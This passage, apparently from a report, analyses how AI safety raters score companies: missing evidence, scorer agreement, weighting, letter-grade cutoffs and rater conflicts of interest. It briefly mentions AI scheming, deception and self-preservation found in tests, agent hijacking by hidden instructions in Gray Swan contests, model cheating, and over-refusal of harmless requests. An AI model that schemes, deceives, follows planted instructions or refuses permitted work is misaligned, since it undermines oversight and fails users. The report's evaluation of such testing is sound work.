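SaferAI gives a company zero for a practice if the company has published nothing about it. Seven of the twelve companies got 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also 0%. This rule can underrate companies with little paperwork, but Stelling and colleagues defend it by arguing that their indicators cover only things companies ought to document publicly. That is reasonable for a rating of commitments, since an outsider cannot hold a company to a promise it never made.

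Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to the eight commitments, although only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A score of 0 means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and the company may still have kept the commitment.

The rule had its largest effect on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 companies got 0% and the average was 17%. Companies have good reason to say little about this, because details of their defences could help a thief. The researchers acknowledge the problem but point out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without much risk.

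AI Lab Watch also gave companies very low scores for security, while the Future of Life Institute left it out for lack of evidence. A company that protects its model weights well but discloses little about how would therefore lose points in the White House study and with AI Lab Watch, but not with the institute.

An indicator can also be empty because it doesn't apply. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for watermarking to companies that make no audio or image models, since they had nothing to watermark. Fourteen of the 16 companies scored 100%. The average was 92.2% across all 16, but 83.9% among the eight that do make such models. The study scored missing evidence as zero and an inapplicable promise as 100%. Each may be the fairest choice, but the second rewards companies for not making audio or image models.

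Surveys let companies fill the gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, while Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. In the results published that July, every company that answered scored higher overall than every company that didn't, with averages of 1.83 and 0.58. Companies that answered also took all the top places in the December 2025 edition. In both editions, however, Z.ai scored lowest among them and was no more than 0.02 ahead of the next company.

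Answering the survey is linked to higher scores partly because taking part is one of the indicators. Answers can also earn credit on other indicators, for instance by describing a whistleblowing policy that a company has not published. But companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer.

Between the two editions, Meta began answering the survey and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, while xAI stopped answering and its grade fell from C to D. Their overall scores moved in the same directions. Much else changed at both companies, including the incidents that reviewers held against xAI, so survey participation can't fully explain the changes in their scores.

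A lack of reported misconduct is harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's governance category covers how a company has treated employees who raise concerns. If nobody has reported retaliation, the company may treat such employees well, or they may be too afraid to speak, so experts can reasonably differ over whether a clean record should count in its favour. The institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. Such agreements can keep complaints out of the public record and make a company look better than it is. The institute also told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to set up whistleblowing policies, even though it knew of no incidents there.

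Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary policies than American ones, partly because binding rules already cover some of the same topics. From December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese regulation for each category, so that they would not mistake a different legal system for a lack of effort. Reviewers then praised Chinese companies for watermarking, which national standards require. A rater that looked only for voluntary policies would not have counted the watermarking.

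### Scores that change afterwards

A rater may also revise a score years after publishing it. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that Refinitiv had made widespread changes to its ESG scores for past years. In the revised data, companies with higher scores had better stock returns, but the original data showed no such link. Two researchers could therefore reach different conclusions from the same rater's scores for the same companies and years if they downloaded the data at different times.

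A rater can legitimately correct its scores when it finds an error or improves its method. This becomes a problem when the old scores disappear, because nobody can check what investors knew at the time or how well the original ratings predicted later events.

AI safety raters face the same choice, although their ratings have a short history. The Future of Life Institute publishes each edition as a dated document. In July 2026 it reprinted all eight overall grades from December 2025, unchanged, next to the new ones. Stelling and colleagues rescored companies that revised their frameworks during the assessment, then rechecked the others for consistency. Rescoring keeps a rating current, but a reader who wants to follow a company over time needs the earlier scores and the version of the framework behind each.

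### How often individual scorers agree

So far we have treated each rater as a single judge, but its scores usually come from several people. If those people disagree, some of the divergence between raters is due to who happened to do the scoring.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator as 0 or 1, with a source and a quotation for each. They gave the same score in 363 cases, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the other 117 and agreed on a final score. The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to vague wording in the commitments and to differences in how detailed the companies' documents were. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to "advance privacy".

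An agreement rate of 75.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

The two scorers disagreed in 24.4% of cases. About 53% of the final scores were 1, and at that rate two people scoring at random would disagree in about 49.8% of cases. Alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore roughly 1 − 0.244 ÷ 0.498 = 0.51.

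Berg and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.55 for the six ESG raters. By the convention they cite, 0.8 is desirable and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. So two members of one team, reading about the same companies with the same list of indicators, initially agreed about as well as six competing ESG raters do, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. The team was also still refining its criteria as it scored, and its discussions should have made the final scores more reliable than the first attempts.

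The disputes averaged about seven per company, out of 30 indicators. OpenAI finished first with 25 points and Microsoft fourth with 22, so deciding a few disputes differently could have changed the order at the top. Apple, with four points, would almost certainly still have been far behind.

The Future of Life Institute does not publish a comparable figure, and outsiders can't calculate one because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Very different sets of grades can produce the same average. Suppose six reviewers graded DeepMind's framework in December 2025. Its score of 2.45 could have come from three grades of B-, two of C+ and one of C, or from two As, a B, a C, a C- and an F. The reviewers would nearly agree in the first case but disagree in the second about whether the framework was excellent or failing.

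The published averages show that reviewers were sometimes divided. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no safety framework, yet each scored 0.55 for that category in December 2025. An F is worth 0 and a D- is worth 0.7, so some reviewers must have given an F for the missing framework while at least one gave a higher grade.

Small disagreements can also change a company's published grade. If one of six reviewers lowers a company's grade in a category by a full letter, its category score falls by 0.17 and its overall score by about 0.03. OpenAI's overall score fell by that amount between December 2025 and July 2026, and its grade in the institute's summary table dropped from C+ to C. Without the individual grades, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's practices got slightly worse or one reviewer graded more strictly.

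Confidentiality may let experts grade a powerful company harshly without fear of the consequences. The institute could keep their names private and still publish the highest and lowest grades in each category, which would at least show where the panel disagreed.

Stelling and colleagues also settled their disagreements before publication and do not report how often the scorers initially differed, but they published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions. A reader who thinks SaferAI was too hard on DeepMind can find the phrases that lowered its score, change the scores for those items and recalculate the total. The frameworks are also public, so another group could score a sample of the 780 items without looking at SaferAI's answers, then calculate the agreement rate that SaferAI left out.

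## How indicators are weighted into one score

Two raters could agree on every indicator and still rank companies differently if they combine the scores differently. Differences in weights account for only 6% of the divergence among ESG raters. They seem to matter little for most AI rankings too, but a small change in weights can change the order of two companies with similar scores.

### The rules

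SaferAI's total score is a weighted average in which each of four categories counts for a quarter. Stelling and colleagues divide each quarter among groups of indicators, and then each group's share among its indicators, according to how much they think each matters for managing risk. An indicator's share of the total is the product of the weights at each level.

In July 2025, for example, good coverage of known risks made up half of a group worth 40% of risk identification, according to the Future of Life Institute. Risk identification was worth 25% of the total score, so this indicator was worth 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5%. Having an executive risk officer was worth 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.17 = 0.85%, based on the weights in the institute's *Risk Governance* (2025). If 65 indicators had equal weights, each would be worth about 1.5%.

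SaferAI also uses several indicators to reward companies for going further on one subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists three with equal weight: whether a company describes how much risk it will accept, whether it puts this partly in numbers, and whether it does so fully. Meta got 90% on the first and 0% on the others, for an average of 30%. xAI got 90%, 75% and 50%, for an average of 71%.

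For some indicators, SaferAI takes the higher of two scores instead of averaging them. A company that does not commit in its framework to running robust tests itself can still get full marks if it commits to robust tests by outsiders.

AI Lab Watch also weights indicators within categories, then weights its seven categories at 27%, 21%, 14%, 12%, 12%, 8% and 6%. Stein-Perlman based the weights on how important each item currently is for safety and how much it reveals about a company. These two criteria can conflict, since an important subject may deserve a low weight if outsiders can learn little about it.

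The Future of Life Institute averages the experts' grades in each category, then averages the six category scores. Experts skip some categories, so each grade counts for more in categories with fewer graders. Each grade makes up 2.4% of a company's overall score in a category graded by seven experts and 5.6% in one graded by three.

An indicator's weight also depends on how many others are in its category. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four, but each category counts for a sixth of the overall score. If an expert weighted the indicators within each category equally, each information sharing indicator would count for 1.7% of the overall score and each existential safety indicator for 4.2%. But experts choose their own weights, and the institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistent grading.

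Wan and colleagues count how many of the Foundation Model Transparency Index's 100 indicators a company satisfies. Each indicator counts equally, so a subject's weight is its number of indicators. The twelve on acquiring training data make up 12% of the score, and splitting each of them in two would nearly double that share.

Artificial Analysis takes an average of two rates and gives more weight to refusals because of the severity of the harms it covers. As an ordinary weighted average, this would be:

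score = w × share of harmful requests refused + (1 − w) × share of harmless requests answered

Here w is more than one half. Of the two imaginary models from earlier, the first refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, and the second manages 95% on both. If refusals count twice as much as answers, the first model scores 86% and the second 95%. The first would score higher only if refusals made up about 90% or more of the score.

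Gray Swan has 16 benchmark results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Averaging each model's results would be misleading, because the two averages would cover different tests.

### Reweighting AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is the easiest rating to recalculate, because it publishes its category scores and their weights. The table shows its scores from July 2025. "Scheming" means an AI fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power.

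| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
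| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total with published weights** | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| **Total with equal weights** | | 25.6% | 20.1% | 15.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

With equal weights, Anthropic's total is (44 + 3 + 68 + 12 + 3 + 35 + 14) ÷ 7 = 25.6%. The top three keep their order, and no company's total changes by more than about two points.

Meta and xAI, however, are now level. They have the same scores in five categories, but Meta has 28% for safety research and 0% for sharing information, while xAI has 0% for research and 28% for sharing information. Meta's original lead of 28 × (0.14 − 0.08) = 1.7 points therefore came entirely from Stein-Perlman's decision to give research more weight than sharing information. The same calculation with the site's final scores, from September 2025, gives the top three about 26%, 20% and 16% and puts xAI ahead of Meta.

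Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI in all seven categories, and DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven, so no weighted average could reverse the order of either pair.

The order of DeepMind and OpenAI is easier to reverse. Moving ten percentage points of weight from safety research to sharing information would put OpenAI narrowly ahead, as it was in the other two ratings that month. But sharing information would then count for 18% of the total and safety research for only 4%, a weighting few people worried about extreme risks would choose.

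A category's stated weight can also differ greatly from its influence on the ranking. Scheming has the second-highest weight, but every company scored between 2% and 8% on it, so it can separate two companies by at most 0.21 × 6 = 1.3 points. Safety research has a lower weight, but its scores range from 0% to 68%, so it can separate them by up to 9.5 points. Even planning, which has the lowest weight, can make slightly more difference than scheming.

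### When weights matter more

Equal weights widen DeepMind's lead over OpenAI on AI Lab Watch from 3.6 points to 4.7, moving AI Lab Watch further from the raters that put OpenAI ahead. This suggests that weights are not the main reason raters disagree about DeepMind. The calculation changes only one rater's weights, so it gives no percentage to compare with the 6% for ESG.

Weights have more effect when two companies have similar totals but different strengths. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%:

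| SaferAI category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | −6 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | −7 |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 3 |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 14 |

If the weight on governance fell from 25% to 20% and the weight on risk identification rose from 25% to 30%, Anthropic's lead would disappear: 0.30 × (−6) + 0.25 × (−7) + 0.25 × 3 + 0.20 × 14 = 0. Any further shift in the same direction would put OpenAI first. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but it would be hard to show that governance deserves exactly 25% rather than 20%.

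The small share of ESG disagreement attributed to weights also depends on what counts as a difference in weight. SaferAI gives governance a quarter of its score, while AI Lab Watch has no governance category, which amounts to a weight of zero. Berg and colleagues' method would classify this as scope divergence, so some of the largest disagreements about what matters are counted under scope rather than weight.

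### What letter grades hide

All 24 overall grades in the summary tables of the Future of Life Institute's last three index editions fit the rule that a company gets a letter grade only when its score reaches that grade's full value. A C+, for example, runs from 2.3 to just below the 2.7 needed for a B-. The three editions include the *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) from that December.

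OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and it lost its C+ because 2.31 had barely qualified. DeepMind kept its C despite a larger drop of 0.07 because its score started further from a grade boundary.

The results chapter still gives OpenAI a C+, while the table gives it a C. The C+ is probably a mistake. It would be correct if the institute rounded to the nearest letter, but then Anthropic's 2.66 would be a B-, and the same chapter gives Anthropic a C+. Axios reported OpenAI's grade as the C from the table.

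Rounding has a larger effect at the bottom of the scale, where the gap between an F (0) and a D- (0.7) is wider than between any other adjacent grades. The institute reported that three companies had failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, and cited this as evidence of a global problem. If it had rounded to the nearest letter, xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) would have received a D-, and only Mistral (0.33) would have failed.

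The Future of Life Institute's website describes a simpler scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, with no pluses or minuses. If the same scores were rounded down on that scale, the top three companies would each get a C, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would also fail, raising the number of failures from three to five.

Z.ai ranks fifth with a score of 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. Their letter grades are the same in five categories, but in governance Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. Averaging the published letter grades would therefore put Alibaba Cloud ahead. Z.ai ranks higher only because the overall scores include fractions that the letter grades leave out.

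A gap of 0.01 is too small to mean much, because one of the five experts could close it by raising a single grade from D to D+. Readers would do better to treat the two companies as tied.

### Averages and weakest parts

When a score is an average, a good result in one area can make up for a failure in another. In July 2025, SaferAI gave xAI 75% for naming who is responsible for each risk and 75% for its procedures for escalating incidents, but 10% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model and 0% for a management risk committee. xAI's average for decision-making was 40%, higher than OpenAI's or DeepMind's.

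The transparency index also allows this. Stanford CRFM reports that Google satisfied none of the indicators on basic information about its model, such as its size and design. Google still came second among the five companies that all the company and document raters cover.

A rater could instead score a company by its weakest part. There is also a middle way, the harmonic mean, which is pulled towards the lower of two scores:

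harmonic mean of a and b = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

| Two scores | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 18% | 10% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

HiveTrace, which ranks filters that screen content for harm, scores each filter by the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content it catches and the share of safe content it lets through. A filter that blocked everything would score zero, whereas a model that refused every request would score 67% on a weighted average that counted refusals double. HiveTrace then takes the harmonic mean again across related sets of tests, so that good results on easy sets do not hide a bad result on another.

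Scoring by the weakest category would change who comes first:

| Rating | Highest average | Highest score for weakest category |
|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Anthropic, 27% | DeepMind, 4% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic and OpenAI, D+ |

Anthropic ranks first in all three ratings when category scores are averaged. If companies were ranked by their weakest category instead, Anthropic would be first in only one rating, and tied there. Its clear lead therefore depends partly on the raters' decision to average.

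The argument for basing the overall score on the weakest part is that strength in one area of safety often can't make up for weakness in another. Anthropic got 68% for safety research but only 3% for preparing to prevent theft of its models, and its research score would not stop a thief. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* applies similar reasoning to the whole industry, arguing that attackers refused by one model will try others until they find a weak one.

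The argument for averaging is that a company's weakest category may also be the one with the least evidence. If AI Lab Watch scored companies only by their weakest category, DeepMind would beat Anthropic by 4% to 3%, a margin that one judgement call could reverse. Anthropic's lowest scores include security, where companies have good reasons to say little, so the rating could depend on what a company keeps secret. An average reduces that risk because it depends on many judgements.

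Scoring companies by their weakest category also discards most of the differences between them. OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek would all get zero from AI Lab Watch, although OpenAI's average is 17% and DeepSeek's is 1%. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta and every company ranked below it would get an F because of existential safety, and Meta could improve in the other five categories without changing its overall grade.

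The lowest score is a better guide than the average when one failure is enough to cause serious harm and the rater can test for it directly, as with a model's safeguards against weapons requests. The average is better for a company's overall conduct, where much of the evidence is thin, because a single error is less likely to determine the result. Publishing the lowest category score beside the average would show readers both.

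## Who pays the raters and who has a stake

Raters can disagree over scope, measurement and weights even when they are all trying to be accurate. Money and personal ties can also give a rater a reason to score a company too high or too low. Economists have studied this most closely in credit ratings, because the largest credit raters earn their fees from the borrowers they rate.

### How fees can inflate a rating

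Until the 1970s, credit raters sold their ratings of corporate bonds to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P followed in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made the old business hard to sustain, since one investor could buy a rating and pass it on to others for almost nothing. Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, everyone else can see the rating for free.

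Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled how this affects a rater's incentives. In their model, the issuer sees a proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and only a rating that the issuer buys becomes public. A rater that gives a bad bond an honest rating therefore loses the sale. If it inflates the rating, it earns the fee but risks its reputation if the bond later defaults. Inflating pays when:

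fee > chance of exposure × value of the future business lost

Suppose the fee is $1 million and exposure would cost the rater $5 million in future business. If the chance of exposure is 10%, inflating the rating brings in $1 million and costs $0.5 million on average. At 30%, the average cost is $1.5 million, which is more than the fee. The model therefore predicts more inflated ratings in booms, when few bonds default and exposure is less likely. It also predicts more when many investors take ratings at face value, because issuers will then pay more for a good one.

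Published ratings can be too high even if every rater is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled issuers who collect several ratings and publish only the best.

Suppose a bond deserves a score of 70, and an honest rater is equally likely to give it 60, 70 or 80. Two raters can produce nine equally likely pairs of scores. The higher score is 80 in five of them, 70 in three and 60 in one, for an average of (5 × 80 + 3 × 70 + 60) ÷ 9 = 74.4. The table also shows a bond that is harder to judge, which each rater scores at 50, 70 or 90:

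| Raters consulted | Average published score, simple bond | Average published score, complex bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 74.4 | 78.9 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 83.3 |

In this example, the published score rises with the number of raters and with how much they disagree, even though no rater is biased. Skreta and Veldkamp concluded that more competition among raters would make the problem worse. Shopping misleads only readers who don't know about it or don't adjust for it, and a reader who knew that the issuer had consulted three raters could adjust. ESG raters disagree far more than credit raters, so a company that could choose which ESG rating to publish would have more to gain than an issuer choosing among credit ratings.

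### What happened when issuers began to pay

The effect of fees is hard to measure because nobody knows what rating a bond would have received if someone else had paid. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's already charged issuers, while S&P charged investors at first and later switched to charging issuers too. Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did on average. After it, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

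Moody's is the benchmark in this comparison. If the bonds themselves had become safer after 1974, both raters should have raised their grades and the gap between them should have remained. S&P's increase was also limited to bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. A general change in S&P's standards would probably have affected other bonds too.

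The study is good evidence that who pays a rater affects its ratings. It doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P could have been too strict when investors paid.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the rise of Fitch from a minor rater to a serious rival of Moody's and S&P. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, they could compare how the two older raters behaved under more and less competition. Ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher where Fitch had a larger share of the market. An increase in Fitch's share from the 25th to the 75th percentile raised them by about a tenth to a half of a step, where one step is the difference between A+ and AA-. The ratings also became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default.

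One possible reason is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. In the earlier example, if a rival reduces the rater's future business from $5 million to $2 million, the expected loss from a 30% chance of exposure is $0.6 million, so the $1 million fee is again worth taking.

Bae, Kang and Wang dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They argued that the industries where Fitch gained most differed from the rest in ways the earlier study had not allowed for. After adjusting for these differences, they found no link between Fitch's share and higher ratings. The evidence that the issuer-pays model raises ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that competition does.

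### Ownership and business ties among ESG raters

ESG raters have traditionally earned most of their income from investors, which should protect them from some of this pressure. But a rater can still have reasons to favor a company that doesn't pay for its rating.

Tang, Yan and Yao (2021), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that raters gave higher scores to "sister firms", companies that had a major shareholder in common with the rater. A large shareholder may choose companies with good records or press them to improve, which could explain the higher scores without bias. The evidence of bias would be stronger if a rater changed its scores after a new ownership tie began.

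*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) examines what happened after Moody's bought Vigeo-Eiris and S&P bought RobecoSAM's ratings business. The takeovers gave companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings a business tie to an ESG rater as well. The ESG raters then gave those clients higher scores, and the increase was larger for clients that did more business with the new owner.

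The higher scores probably don't reflect real improvement by the clients, because they were less informative about later ESG news. They did benefit both sides commercially, as the clients issued more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and the credit raters kept the clients' business. The clients were paying for credit ratings, but the bias appeared in ESG scores from a rater with the same owner. An AI rater could face a similar conflict if it publishes some scores for free and sells other services to the companies it scores.

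### Where AI companies can choose their evaluators

None of the seven AI raters waits for a company to order a rating. The Future of Life Institute graded xAI and Mistral although neither answered its latest survey, and Gray Swan says it tests each new release and publishes every result. A company therefore can't avoid a bad score by declining to buy a rating, as a bond issuer can. It can still sometimes avoid being scored, as Mistral's absence from SaferAI's ratings shows.

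Companies have much more control over the outside testing they describe in their model cards. They choose which testers to invite, what to show them and when. A developer that commissioned three tests and described only the most favourable one would gain in the same way as the bond issuer in the table. There is no public evidence that developers do this, but readers of a model card usually can't tell how many tests a company commissioned.

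The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records the terms of some of these tests. For one model, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research looked for signs of misalignment, such as deception and attempts at self-preservation. They could publish independently, but the model's developer had to review the text first and could remove parts of it. The developer also wrote its own summary of their main findings.

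An outside evaluator may not run its own tests. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, repeating this would have taken too many resources, so the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. That is a sensible use of experts' time, but it makes them more dependent on what the company shows them. *Frontier AI auditing*, a paper that proposes standards for independent audits, describes most assessments as relying on public information or on limited access that developers control by contract.

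Access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that the company won't invite it to test the next model. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey of companies included six questions on external testing before release. The institute's reviewers had already criticised Google DeepMind for paying its testers, but an unpaid tester who depends on the company for access also has a reason to be lenient.

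### Donors and former employees

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes unusually detailed information about its income. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce took no money directly from AI developers and says it has carried out no paid evaluations. If it does carry out any, it will disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same.

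Some donors who work at an AI company probably give because they want evaluators to scrutinise their employer. But the two groups supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue, and much of their wealth may depend on how well their companies do. An evaluator could hesitate to publish something that would upset so many of its donors, even if none of them asked it for anything.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that such ties run through the whole field. He focuses on the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes Transluce. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight and previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley also directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk.

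The forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to have a conflict-of-interest policy. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. His example is an evaluator who gets a lucrative job offer from a company while assessing it and worries that a bad review would end the evaluator's access.

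These are real gaps, but Bak-Coleman goes further when he describes the evaluations as captured by the industry. To show that, he would need to find results that evaluators had softened or withheld, which a list of their former employers and donors cannot establish. Stricter rules that excluded everyone who has worked at an AI company would also leave fewer capable evaluators, because many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models learned to do it at the companies that build them.

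### Gray Swan, its customers and OpenAI

Of the raters, Gray Swan has the closest commercial relationship with the companies it rates. *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents* (Nusca, 2026) reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the developer Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for its latest large contest, in which people tried to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. When Gray Swan announced a $40 million funding round, it called itself the security company trusted by "every major frontier lab".

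Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers comparisons with competing models and findings they can cite in model cards. The company also sells training that makes a model's safeguards harder to remove. This resembles the arrangement that Li, Lou and Zhang studied. In both cases, the public scores are free, but the companies being scored pay the rater for other services.

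Gray Swan also has a personal tie to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who co-founded Gray Swan and has served as its chief scientist. He sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that the committee can halt the release of a model. The OpenAI Foundation still named Kolter as the committee's chair when it announced a new member in September 2026.

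If Gray Swan publishes a bad result for a released OpenAI model, it may therefore raise doubts about a release that its own co-founder's committee allowed. Kolter's two roles could also make OpenAI safer by giving its board someone who understands how people attack models. But readers of the tracker would reasonably want to know that he holds both roles.

Both roles are public, and OpenAI mentioned Kolter's position at Gray Swan when it appointed him in 2024. The tracker has an independence policy, a way to report errors and a public record of changes. Gray Swan says that it hides models' names in its contests. This stops contestants from going easier on a favourite developer, but it doesn't affect the tests that Gray Swan writes and runs itself.

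Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder, dealt with a similar conflict by giving up his stake in Gray Swan in 2024. Critics had pointed out that a California AI safety bill he supported could bring the company business. He stayed on as an unpaid adviser.

Being a customer doesn't appear to guarantee a good score. According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a model from Google, another customer, did worst. OpenAI's strong results are plausible because FAR.AI separately found OpenAI's model among the hardest to attack. Neither comparison rules out a small advantage for OpenAI. FAR.AI tested an older model for a different weakness, and Gray Swan keeps its questions private, so outsiders can't rerun its test.

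Customers may also score better even if the scoring is fair. Suppose a developer pays Gray Swan to attack a model before release and fixes the weaknesses it finds. The model may become safer in general, or it may mainly become better at resisting the kinds of attack that Gray Swan uses. It would score well either way, but only a general improvement would protect people from attackers who use other methods. A tracker that used attacks from several unrelated groups could help show which kind of improvement the developer had made.

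Gray Swan also has its own safety product, Cygnet, to promote. On 2 December 2026, it added a test result for an NVIDIA model labelled with Cygnet. Gray Swan has an interest in that result, so an outside group would be a better judge of how well the product works. At the same time, Gray Swan credited Meta on the cheating benchmark, which suggests that Meta had some part in a test that covers its own models.

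### Raters who helped to shape what they rate

SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues, who disclose this, rank the framework third of twelve, with a score of 24%. A framework written with SaferAI's help would probably do well even if the scoring were perfectly fair, because SaferAI knew what it thought a good framework should contain.

SaferAI doesn't appear to have been generous to G42 on every item. It gave G42 25% on whether a company has an executive risk officer, because G42 mentioned a related position without describing it in detail. Cohere and Microsoft got the same score for the same reason. One item out of 65 can't rule out favouritism elsewhere, but SaferAI published its reasoning, so anyone can check the others.

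Stelling and colleagues also have an intellectual stake. They base their indicators on an approach to risk management that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the assessment, and others proposed in 2025. If companies raise their scores by adopting that approach, its influence grows. Many researchers test companies against ideas they helped develop, and these ideas draw on long experience in other industries. Still, an expert with a different view of good risk management might rank the frameworks differently.

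Kevin Klyman, an author of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, created a conflict of interest when he started work at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised all the scores before then, that Klyman took no further part, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Bommasani is also an author of the index, so his review was independent of Google but not of the project.

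People usually discuss a job before they start it, so when those discussions began matters more than the start date. Google's score at least shows no obvious sign of special treatment. It fell 6 points from the previous edition, compared with 5 for Anthropic and 2 for Amazon. The scores also depend on specific disclosures that other researchers can look up.

Artificial Analysis developed its list of risks to measure with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make AI models, and with support from 24 other organisations. The Safety Index began with harms that these industry partners identified as the most serious.

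A company that helps choose what a rating covers could steer it away from the company's own weaknesses without changing any scores. The first version omits bias, manipulation and privacy, which could be convenient for some developers, although Artificial Analysis gives other reasons for the omission. It may also matter that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are not among the partners, although Meta wrote CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests that Artificial Analysis adapted for the index.

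### Reasons to be too harsh

Fees, access and jobs give raters a reason to be lenient. The credit and ESG studies mostly concern this pressure, but some AI raters may also benefit when companies score badly.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and low grades help its case. It also grades companies partly on whether they agree with it, through one indicator that credits them for endorsing the superintelligence statement it organised and another that covers their positions on AI regulation.

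The endorsement indicator probably has little effect on the overall grades. If the indicators in its category are weighted equally, it counts for about 1.7% of the overall score, so going from no credit to an A would raise a company's score by about 0.07 points. But OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points in July 2026, so if the experts gave it no credit on this indicator, full credit for endorsing the statement could have raised its grade to a C+.

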